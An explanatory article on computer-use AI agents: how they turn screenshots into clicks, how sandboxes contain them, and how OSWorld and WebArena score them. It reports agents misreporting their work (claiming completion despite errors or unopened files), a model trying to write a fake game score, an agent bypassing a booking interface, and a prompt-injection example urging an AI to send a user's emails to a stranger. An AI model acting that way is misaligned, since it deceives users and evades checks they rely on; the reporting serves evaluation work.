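# Computer-use agents: how well they operate desktops and browsers, how remote virtual machines contain them, and how long they can work alone

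## What computer-use agents are and how they came about

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, the windows, buttons, menus and text fields that a person sees on screen. The agent receives pictures of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolling, so it can work in a spreadsheet, a web shop or an accounting program without any special connection to them. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced an early system of this kind, describes the process as a loop. First, a screenshot is added to what the model has already received. The model then reasons in writing about what to do next, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and clicks, scrolls or types. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task finished or needs something from the user.

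A chatbot asked how to book a campsite returns written instructions, and the user does the booking. A computer-use agent given the same request opens the booking site, searches for dates and fills in the form, and it may stop to ask before it pays. The industry uses the word "agent" loosely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defined agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently", a definition the software developer Willison (2025) recorded in *Introducing Operator*. That definition also covers many systems that don't operate a computer through its screen.

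Most of those other agents work through application programming interfaces (APIs), which software makers provide so that one program can send commands to another. An agent with access to a calendar's API can create an appointment with one structured request and receive confirmation in text, without having to find a button or wait for a page to load.

Scripted office automation is older than both. A script replays a fixed procedure, such as opening a certain page, copying the field with a certain internal label and pasting it into a form. It is fast and cheap to run, but it breaks when a web page's layout changes. The marketing post *Computer-Using Agents* gives this weakness as the main case for agents. An agent gets a fresh picture of the screen each time and can often cope with a button that has moved, but it is less predictable. A script does the same thing on every run, whereas OpenAI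 found that its agent's success at finding a concert hall to rent in London depended heavily on whether the user spelled out the exact hours and pointed to the site's search filters.

### Why use the screen when code is faster

A program can book an appointment with one API request, but doing it through the screen may take a series of screenshots and clicks, each of which takes time, costs money and can go wrong. People accept this because much software has no suitable API. Its maker may never have built one, may have built one that covers only some functions, or may not let outsiders use it. OpenAI calls these cases the "long tail" of digital work, meaning the many programs that each have too few users to justify a custom connection. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, draws the same contrast for businesses, which without screen-based agents would have to pay developers to build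 an integration for every application an AI system needs.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the argument in more general terms when it released its first computer-use model. In *Developing a computer use model*, it wrote that developers had previously made tools to fit the model, but could now make the model fit the tools people already use. Both companies had an agent to promote, but the argument holds without relying on their word, because an agent that can use a screen needs no cooperation from whoever wrote the software. Many websites do try to keep programs out with puzzles called CAPTCHAs, which OpenAI trained its first agent to hand back to the user.

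In practice, developers mix the methods. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, opens with an example in which the model can also edit text files and run typed commands directly, and it recommends a separate browser tool for tasks that stay inside web pages. Such a system is still a computer-use agent because it can use the screen when the quicker methods aren't available.

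### The parts of an agent

The same documentation gives an example in which a user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The *model* is the AI itself, a large neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. It runs on the AI company's servers and has no direct contact with the desktop, so it acts by writing *tool calls*, which are requests for single actions in a fixed format. One call in the example is for a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. Anthropic currently offers 17 kinds of call for operating a desktop, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, typing, pressing a key combination, scrolling, waiting, and zooming in on small print.

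The *harness*, the software around the model, turns these requests into real clicks. It supplies screenshots, carries out tool calls, returns the results and manages how much of a long session the model can still see. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Astra, launched in September 2026, scored far higher on a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations with OpenAI's own harness than with the test's standard one. Test results therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

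One round of observing the screen and acting on it is a *step*, which may include several tool calls. In the cat example, the model can ask in a single reply for a click on the browser's address bar, the typed words "pictures of cats" and a new screenshot. Anthropic instructs developers to run these calls in order and stop at the first failure, because the typed words go wherever the click landed. A company that wants a person to approve important actions has to check before each call, because an agent can finish a purchase or deletion within one step. The loop ends when the model replies without asking for another action, or when the harness reaches its round limit. Anthropic's sample program sets that limit at ten by default, mainly so that a stuck agent does not run up a bill.

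The agent also needs a computer to act on. This can be the user's own, but developers often provide a *virtual machine* (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on a physical machine but is isolated from it. If the agent deletes the wrong folder in a VM, the folders on the physical machine remain. A VM is one kind of *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic distributes its sample system in a container, a lighter kind of sandbox that shares the core of the host's operating system. The container includes a small Linux desktop, the Firefox browser and the LibreOffice suite. A remote sandbox runs in a data centre, and the user reaches it over the internet.

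A sandbox limits what an agent can access, but the agent may still read malicious instructions. For example, a web page may contain a sentence telling any AI that reads it to ignore its instructions and send the user's latest emails to a stranger. Placing text in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions is called *prompt injection*. It works because the user's request and the page's contents both reach the model as input, and the model has to infer which has authority. Anthropic identified this danger when it first released computer use. Two years later, it had trained its models to resist such text and added automatic scanning of screenshots, but it still tells developers that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even against the user's instructions.

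### From test websites to products

The research that shaped these products began with measurement. In July 2023, *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way to check each result. Earlier test environments used simplified websites or stored copies of pages, and an agent using stored copies could visit only what someone had saved. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, picked the four most prominent kinds of site, and built a working version of each: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing a store's content. They hosted the sites themselves so that every agent would see the same pages. In one of the 812 tasks, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums in an encyclopedia, work out an efficient route between them on a map, and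 write the route into a file in a code repository.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the file ended up with the right contents instead of comparing the agent's clicks with a model answer, because most tasks can be done well in several ways. They also gave tasks to people. People's success rate on a benchmark's tasks is its *human baseline*. Without one, nobody can tell whether an agent that fails a third of the tasks is clumsy or whether the tasks are hard or badly worded.

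In April 2024, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended WebArena's approach from the browser to whole desktops. Its 369 tasks run on real operating systems and involve ordinary office programs, files and websites, sometimes several in one task. The models of the day failed mostly because they could not reliably find the right spot on the screen to click, a skill researchers call grounding, and because they did not know how the programs worked. OSWorld became the usual benchmark for computer use, and its maintainers have replaced it twice, with a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and with OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026.

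Anthropic was the first leading AI company to release a computer-use product, opening the feature to developers as a public test on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called it experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Willison's *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) pointed out that Anthropic supplied the model but no hosted VM, so customers had to provide their own machine.

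For that release, Anthropic had trained the model to use a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Its researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The model could not yet drag or zoom, both of which are now standard tool calls. It viewed the screen as a series of screenshots, so it missed any notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. While staff were filming demonstrations for the launch, Claude clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

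OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which supplied both the model and a browser running on OpenAI's servers. Subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT plan could watch it work and take control at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described an agent that handles routine clicking, asks for approval before it places an order or sends an email, and hands over to the user for passwords and payment details. Later products have kept this division of labour in various forms. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) observed that every demonstration involved something people could already do easily without an agent, such as buying concert tickets or ordering groceries. In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent.

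During 2026, computer use moved from separate trial products into companies' main models. In February, Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced a system that completes tasks on a virtual computer, as Forlini recounts. In March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which can work across spreadsheets, documents and presentations, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities*. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists uses that are closer to a day's office work than Operator's were: updating customer records, organising a calendar, installing and testing software, and plotting scientific data. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that subscribers can use them in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks, and in its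 coding tool Codex, and that developers can build on them through the API.

Unlike Operator, Anthropic's consumer product works on the user's own computer. By October 2026, Claude could keep working there while the user was elsewhere, as long as the machine stayed awake with the app open, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Computer Use* (2026). This is convenient because the user's files and logged-in accounts are already there, but it gives up the separation provided by a sandbox, which Anthropic's documentation for outside developers describes as a requirement for computer use.

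Scores have risen as the products have developed. On the original OSWorld, the best model completed 12.24% of tasks in tests by the benchmark's creators in April 2024, and OpenAI's agent completed 38.1% in the company's own tests in January 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a different test, and that figure includes credit for partly finished tasks. In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, the consultant Furze (2026) concluded from the September models that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved", based on a handful of simple examples, most of them chores that came up while writing the article. In the same week, Forlini noted that AI computer use was still not a mainstream part of working life for most people.

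An agent that handles short chores while its user watches may still be a poor choice for a long, unsupervised job. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent such a job needs answers to three questions. How do agents compare with people on the same tasks, including tasks that take a person hours? What does a remote machine protect, and what does it leave exposed, when the agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions? How long can the agent work alone before a person has to check on it?

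## How an agent turns a screenshot into a click

An agent works in a loop of looking at the screen and acting on it. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a study by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, illustrates this loop with a small spreadsheet that lists quantities of paper, ink and tape for May and June. May has a total of 184, but June's total is blank. The agent has to enter June's total in cell C5 and save the file.

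### From one picture to the next

The harness begins by taking a screenshot. The harness often has to shrink the image before sending it, because AI companies limit the size of the images their models accept. For example, Anthropic's sample code has a display size of 1,512 by 982 pixels and allows 1.15 million pixels per image, so the harness shrinks the screenshot to 88% of its width and height.

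The model adds June's figures of 130, 52 and 18 to get 200, and locates the empty cell below them. In the published example, it outputs commands to click 210 pixels from the left and 237 from the top, type 200 and press Enter. Those coordinates refer to the screenshot the model received, so on the display assumed above, the harness has to divide both by 0.88 and click at 239 and 269. Without the division, the click lands about 30 pixels too high and too far left. Spreadsheet rows are often only 20 pixels high, so the agent would type 200 over June's figure for ink or tape. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* ranks shrinking screenshots before sending them as the most effective single improvement developers can make.

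Programs need a moment to respond, so the harness waits before it takes the next screenshot. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click. The new screenshot shows 200 in cell C5 and the word "Saved" at the top of the window, because Excel's web version saves automatically. The job is done, so the loop ends. In a desktop program, the model would also have had to press Ctrl+S. Google documents the same cycle for its own models, but adds that a safety system can block an action and end the run.

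The second screenshot is the agent's only evidence that the click and the typing worked. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking. The company suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step, describe what it shows, and try again if the step failed.

### Other ways to read the screen and act on it

Some agents read text as well as pictures, or instead of them. Operating systems and browsers can supply an *accessibility tree*, a text description of the elements on the screen that is also used by screen-reading software for blind people. A web page's source code contains similar information. A model can use this text to pick out a button by its name, without judging its position from a picture. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, describes these texts as long and repetitive, which gives the model much more to read.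 The texts can also be incomplete. For example, Office for the web draws much of its interface as an image, so an agent can't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page source.

Grouping several actions in one reply, as in Anthropic's cat-picture example, saves time because the model replies less often. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, says that the company's early tool allowed only one action per reply, while the current one allows several. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) found that Qwen-UI-Agent, a Chinese model, grouped about 40% of its actions in tests. The model chooses the later actions in a group before seeing the results of the earlier ones, so grouping suits predictable sequences such as clicking a field and typing into it.

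OpenAI recommends mixing clicks with code for work that involves repetition or conditions, such as making the same correction in every row that meets some test. The model writes a short script for the repetitive part and looks at screenshots when it needs to. Doing such a job through the screen alone may take hundreds of clicks, and *HybridCUA* (2026) argues that long sequences raise the risk that one error leads to others.

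Code is also more exact, because a command specifies what it will change, whereas the effect of a click depends on which window is in front, what has loaded and where each button appears. For these reasons, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends commands wherever they cover the task and the agent has permission to use them, with the screen as a fallback.

### Finding the right spot

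Early agents often needed help with grounding, which means finding the right spot to click. Some harnesses drew numbered marks over the buttons so that the model could choose one by number, and others passed the model's description of its target to a second model trained only to locate it. According to *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), this changed as developers generated training examples in bulk by pairing screenshots with the name and position that software already records for each element it draws. Current models write the coordinates themselves, as ordinary text.

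The usual test is ScreenSpot-Pro, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built because existing tests used cropped pictures and simple programs. They had people with at least five years' experience of professional software, such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, capture screenshots during their normal work and mark the target for each instruction. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, covering 23 applications. The model succeeds if the point it chooses falls inside the marked target. An average target covers 0.07% of the screen, which in a picture of 1.15 million pixels is the area of a square about 28 pixels wide.

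The best model that Li and colleagues tried in early 2025 found 18.9% of the targets. They raised that to 48.1% without further training by having a second model guess which part of the screen to search, cropping the picture to that part, and repeating. Anthropic's current zoom action uses the same principle. By October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reported 52.8% for a small specialised model that narrows its search in several rounds. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 76.9% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, both without tools, and listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87.3%.

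A model that scores 92.7% still misses about one target in 14. But these targets are smaller and more crowded than most targets in everyday software, and an agent at work can see from the next screenshot that it has missed. The test does not measure whether a model knows which button a job requires, because each instruction identifies a single correct target.

### When the screen changes before the click

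A click aimed at the right spot in a screenshot can still miss because the screen may change before the agent clicks. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. In that time, a page can finish loading and push a button down, or a message can appear over it. The length of the pause after each action is also a guess. The paper found fixed waits of zero to ten seconds in the agent programs distributed with OSWorld.

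Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated the problem with a balloon that drifts across the screen while the agent tries to click it. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, succeeded every time when the screen paused until the model responded. When the balloon kept moving at eight pixels a second, the model always missed, even though it responded before the deadline. Chen and Wang then had the harness check the latest screenshot just before clicking and shift the click to the balloon's new position. Success rose from 0% to 100%, although the model's response time did not change.

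Asking the model to think again, a more obvious remedy, can make things worse. When the balloon moved at two pixels a second, the original click hit it in all 100 trials. When Chen and Wang instead restarted the model with a newer screenshot, the extra delay made it miss in all 100. Restarting did work when the screen changed once and then stayed still. When the task was to type a login code that changed after two seconds, the agent succeeded in 98 trials.

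Adjusting the click works only if the harness has been told what to look for, and Chen and Wang wrote a separate adjustment for each task. It also can't help when the right action has changed, as when a trading signal reverses. Su and colleagues' more general approach adds a very small second model that monitors the screen continuously and can interrupt the main model, cancel an outdated click, or end the wait once a page is ready. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, it raised success from 39.5% to 44.2%. On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, it cut the time spent outside the model's reasoning by a third, but success was about the same, at 68.0% against 66.3%. Most desktop software doesn't change while the agent thinks, so the timing problem there mainly slows the agent down.

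### Office work through screenshots alone

The spreadsheet example comes from a study that Artificial Analysis published on 8 December 2026. The company had planned to build a benchmark but published its findings instead because the best models did so well. It gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents received screenshots and could click, scroll and type, but had no accessibility tree, no text from inside the documents and no direct access to the files. Most tasks allowed 120 rounds and up to two hours. A program that used no AI model then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

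GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These are average scores, not the share of tasks completed without a mistake. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line. All four models scored at least 99.5% on the other 50 tasks. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but found no fair version that separated the best models by their skill with a browser.

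The models lost points mainly by misreading the screen. Artificial Analysis examined the errors of seven models and attributed 48% to 100% of each one's lost points to misreading. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to faulty clicking, typing or saving. Misreading is harder for an agent to catch than a bad click. If a model reads June's 52 as 62, it will enter a total of 210, see 210 in the cell in the next screenshot, and find nothing wrong.

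The agents' own reports usually left out these mistakes. Across all the models, 400 attempts ran to completion but lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Running a task again can fix only some of the mistakes, because for four models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt.

Coding agents also report their work overconfidently. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on reviewing collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. These reports were wrong because the agents skipped work, while the office agents mostly misread it, but in both cases someone has to check the result instead of relying on the agent's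 account.

### Clicks or code

Artificial Analysis also ran the office tasks without a browser, giving the models the files and a tool for running code. The top models scored two to three points higher this way. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files each, using code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. Screenshots account for part of the browser's higher cost. Anthropic puts each one at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for what a model reads and writes.

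Other comparisons also found that code is faster, but not that it is more accurate. *OpenComputer* (May 2026) compared typed commands with screen control on tasks suited to both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 141 seconds per task with typed commands and 622 seconds through the screen. But agents passed more tasks through the screen, where Sonnet passed 73.0% and GPT-5.4 passed 75.2%.

In June, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in a stricter comparison, *GUI vs. CLI*. They tested screen agents and command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same goals, starting conditions and checks. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line agents relied on "skills", packaged instructions for controlling each program, but many functions had none. After the researchers used the benchmark's own checks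 to find missing skills and added them, the command-line result rose to 69.3%.

The accuracy of code therefore depends on whether the program has commands for what the job requires. Spreadsheets and text documents are easy to edit with code, which helps explain why code did so well in the office study. When the same functions are available through code and on the screen, a capable model may do about equally well with either. Aggarwal and Welleck built matching screen and text controls for four navigation and image-marking tasks. The same model's scores differed by no more than four points, and were higher with the screen controls on two of the tasks.

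### Whether agents succeed by avoiding the interface

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) took a much less favourable view. The company has a commercial interest in the argument because it is developing a competing design, in which one model plans and a faster one handles the mouse and keyboard. It pointed to OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, of which the best model at the time completed 20.6%. It argued that many of the successes came from avoiding the interface. In a hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the site sends reservations, and submitted one directly. In a game-playing task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a score of 150 into the game's records.

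Steelman Labs argues that models work around interfaces because they can't use them as well as people do. The office study is strong evidence against this for ordinary, static software. Its agents couldn't read the page source, run scripts or open the files, and five models still lost no points to clicking or typing errors. Those models are also newer than the ones Steelman Labs discussed. Steelman Labs' claim that direct clicking would be cheaper doesn't hold for office files either, since with today's agents, editing them through the browser costs two to three times as much as using code. An agent that uses code for such work may be choosing the cheaper method, whether or not it could manage the clicks. The hotel booking differs because finding a website's hidden booking address takes more work than writing a script to edit a file.

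Steelman Labs has better evidence on interfaces that move. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require ordinary reaction times and mouse control. People succeed at these tasks more than 95% of the time, and models succeed far less often. Chen and Wang found similar results. In one of their tests, a model correctly identified a notification to click but took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification disappeared after four. The office study couldn't have revealed this kind of weakness, because a spreadsheet doesn't change while the agent is deciding what to do.

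Agents often choose commands when they have them. Qwen-UI-Agent used them for 55.1% of its actions on OSWorld 2.0. A benchmark that checks only the final result scores a typed command the same as a series of clicks, so a high score doesn't show that the agent could do the job in a program it can operate only through the graphical interface. Bypassing the interface can also skip checks built into it, such as a warning before a booking becomes final.

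## How OSWorld and WebArena test agents, and what agents score

OSWorld and WebArena both use a script to score each run by its result rather than the agent's clicks, a method known as *final-state scoring*. This works only if every run starts from the same state and the script accepts every correct solution. Much of the work on both benchmarks since their release has aimed to meet these two conditions.

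### How an OSWorld task works

Each OSWorld task has a configuration file with instructions for preparing the computer and checking the result. The benchmark's software starts a VM from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a computer's complete state. It then downloads the files the task needs, opens them in the right programs and arranges the windows. Many tasks are meant to begin partway through a piece of work, because people often ask for help when they already have something open. Each task uses a short list of setup commands because a separate snapshot for each one would take up gigabytes of storage.

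In an example task from XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the agent has to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the user's cursor position in a document. The setup commands open the document in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor, and press the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line.

The agent then receives the instruction and a view of the screen, and can use the mouse and keyboard or wait. The run ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the first tests. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they involve a feature that the program has dropped or never had, and the agent gets credit for these only if it declares them impossible.

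Next, the checking script collects evidence from the VM. In one task, the agent has to delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome. The script reads Chrome's cookie data and passes the run if Amazon's cookies are gone, whether or not the agent used the settings menu. For a spreadsheet task, the script checks the contents of the saved file. Some correct answers change over time, such as the number of citations a researcher's paper has, so the script looks up the current value when it checks the agent's answer. A run scores 1 or 0, or on some tasks a fraction for a partly correct result.

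The 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, mainly because its free programs are easier to set up and inspect. They cover Chrome, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, the GIMP image editor, the VS Code editor for programmers, and LibreOffice's programs for spreadsheets, documents and presentations. They also cover basic tools such as the file manager and the terminal. The agent needs only one program in 268 tasks and several in the other 101. Eight tasks involve Google Drive and often fail during setup because of network problems, so the maintainers let testers drop them and report results on 361.

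Nine computer science students built the tasks over three months, taking many of them from tutorials, help forums and videos. They spent about two hours per task writing and testing the checks. The median task took a person under two minutes.

### Repairing the tasks

In the 15 months after OSWorld's release, AI companies and researchers reported about 300 problems with it. A team of about ten people spent two months fixing them and released the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025. Its maintainers at XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, wrote that reliable scoring had taken far more work than they expected.

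Many tasks had broken because they relied on live websites. Some sites had changed their layout, so the script looked for evidence in the wrong part of the page. Others had begun to block automated visitors, and an internet speed-testing site had removed the download option that one task required. The maintainers rewrote the affected scripts and replaced some sites, for example using Ticketek instead of the ticket seller SeatGeek.

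In other tasks, the setup could go wrong before the agent began. In the screenshot task, the setup commands could press the down arrow before Writer had finished loading, leaving the cursor on the wrong line. The new version waits for Writer to open.

The scripts also rejected some good work. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document that has an empty line between them. An agent can reasonably change the empty line's spacing or leave it alone, and the script now accepts both. Some tasks marked as impossible turned out to be possible. For example, VS Code's built-in options couldn't change the editor's background as one task required, but an add-on could.

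The maintainers mostly changed the scripts rather than the instructions, to keep new scores roughly comparable with old ones. They also moved testing to rented cloud machines, where 50 VMs can run at once and a full test takes less than an hour instead of more than ten hours.

The revision also introduced verified scores. Before then, developers tested agents on their own machines, and some altered the tasks in ways that raised their scores. To get a verified score, a developer now gives its agent's code to the maintainers, who run it. According to *OSWorld*'s project page, institutions that the maintainers trust can submit records of their own runs instead. Companies still publish scores from private tests.

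### Scores on OSWorld

The best OSWorld result in April 2024 was 12.24%, by GPT-4 using the accessibility tree without screenshots. No model that received only screenshots scored above 5.8%. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and their success rate stayed between 70% and 75% for every type of software. GPT-4's success rate ranged from 3% on tasks involving several programs to 27% on tasks in VS Code and GIMP.

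Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' list of verified scores as of 7 August 2026. The table below combines some of those scores with earlier results and a figure from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The first two rows are for the original OSWorld tasks, and the rest are for OSWorld-Verified.

| Date | Agent | Score | Type | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
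| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% | Single model | OSWorld's creators |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Single model | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | System that runs code | XLANG Lab |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Single model | XLANG Lab |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 | 72.6% | System that runs code and makes ten attempts | XLANG Lab |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Single model | OpenAI |
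| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | System that runs code | XLANG Lab |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Single model | XLANG Lab |

Scores for single models should be compared separately from scores for larger systems, which may use one model to plan and another to find the right spot to click. Many systems also run code. These additions can raise a score considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% inside a system built by the company Pointer.

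Some systems also try each task several times and submit the attempt that looks best. Simular's Agent S3 averaged 62.6% with GPT-5 when it made one attempt per task and reached 69.9% when it made ten. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but it costs more. It works on a benchmark because each attempt gets a fresh VM, whereas an agent that tries ten times to send an email from a real account could send ten emails.

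Systems passed the human score of 72.36% before single models did. In October 2025, TheAGI Company reported 76.26% for its system, OSAgent, in its own tests. The first verified score above the human one was Agent S3's in December, by about one task. Single models followed in 2026. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March. In April, the maintainers verified 73.1% for Kimi K2.6, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 80.4% for H Company's Holo3, a model trained specifically for computer use. The human score comes from the original tasks, before they were repaired, so these results don't show exactly when agents overtook people.

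By August, the best verified system was about 15 tasks ahead of the best verified single model. Each score came from a single run, and an agent's score can vary between runs. Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The gap between the two leading companies' own figures is smaller than that. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores, lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

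Test settings can matter much more than that. In the maintainers' runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and later replaced this with 85.4%, the average of five runs with a revised harness. The revisions included fixing the zoom tool and letting the model write more in each turn. Part of the rise in scores during 2026 therefore came from better harnesses and test settings.

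As of October 2026, the most recent strong result on Steel.dev's list was 82.0%, which the Chinese company Xiaomi reported in September for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The list had no score for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had tested on OSWorld 2.0, so the record on OSWorld-Verified may be higher than the August figures.

### How WebArena checks a task

WebArena avoids OSWorld's trouble with live websites because testers host its four main sites themselves. They include a forum modelled on Reddit and a copy of GitLab for sharing code. WebArena also provides a map, an English Wikipedia, a calculator, a notepad and some user manuals. Zhou and colleagues filled the sites with samples of real content and provided scripts that reset them to the same starting state. They also gave the user the agent acts for a history on each site, so a task can be to find out when the user last bought shampoo.

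WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in. In one, the agent must create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another. Tasks from the same template can differ greatly in difficulty. Making a personal copy of one code project on GitLab takes a few clicks, but copying every project Facebook has published there requires repeating them many times. Among 61 templates on which early models had some success, GPT-4 completed every version for only four.

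If the task is a question, the script compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Some answers must match exactly, such as "Samantha Jones" for the customer with the most cancelled orders. When the task asks for a customer's name and email address, the answer passes if it contains both, whatever the wording around them. When an answer can be written in many ways, such as a walking time of two hours and 58 minutes or "2:58", a language model judges whether it means the same as the reference.

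Some tasks require the agent to find a page, such as the list of code changes waiting for the user's review. For these, the script checks the address in the browser.

When a task requires a change to a site, a short program looks up the result on the relevant page or in the site's database. In one task, the agent has to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The program finds the latest post, then checks that it is in the New York section and contains the words "a car in NYC". An agent that reports posting the question but never submitted it fails this check.

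WebArena also includes impossible tasks, such as finding the shop's phone number, which appears nowhere on the site. The agent should reply that the information isn't available. In the first tests, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks when instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible. Without that instruction, its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, which became the usual baseline for WebArena. People completed 78.24% of the tasks.

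### Scores on WebArena and WebArena-Verified

No agent on Steel.dev's WebArena list had passed the human score by mid-October 2026. The leader was WebTactix, which uses the open Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 for planning, decisions and other roles. In February, its developers reported a score of 74.3%, which excludes 13 of the 812 tasks. WebTactix completed 594 tasks, or 73.2% of the full set. OpAgent, which combines Gemini 3 Pro with a model trained to locate items on the screen, reached 71.6%, and ColorBrowserAgent, which uses GPT-5, reached 71.2%.

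The best single model on the list, Kimi K2.5, scored 58.9% in Moonshot AI's own test in February. Nvidia added one of the newest entries in October, reporting 50.9% for a compressed version of its open model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt.

These scores are lower than those on OSWorld-Verified, but this is weak evidence that agents find websites harder than desktops. The leading entries include no 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tested on its own. Faults in the benchmark also hold scores down. About a fifth of its tasks have ambiguous instructions or faulty checks, and Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, estimate that scores will level off at around 80% as a result. They also found that the map's search function stopped working properly in April 2025, which affects many of the 128 tasks that aren't on the benchmark's other sites.

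Agents can score much higher on altered versions of WebArena. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)* lists a January 2026 score of 86.3% on a modified version for Eous, an agent that uses GPT-5. GPT-5 with a basic WebArena harness scored 26.4% on the same version. Neither score should be ranked with scores on the standard tasks.

Researchers at the business software company ServiceNow released a more careful repair, WebArena-Verified, after auditing the tasks and reference answers and writing checks that always give the same verdict on the same result. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on this version using both screenshots and the pages' underlying structure. In April, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured 60.1% for the older GPT-5.2 in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*. Their agent read pages through a different harness,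 so the seven-point gap is not due only to the difference between the models.

In October, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Yonsei University in South Korea reported a slightly higher score in *Web$hell*, 67.9% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Their new interface turns each web page into an organised list of its contents and available actions. The agent searches the list and requests an action by its address, and the interface operates the corresponding control on the live page.

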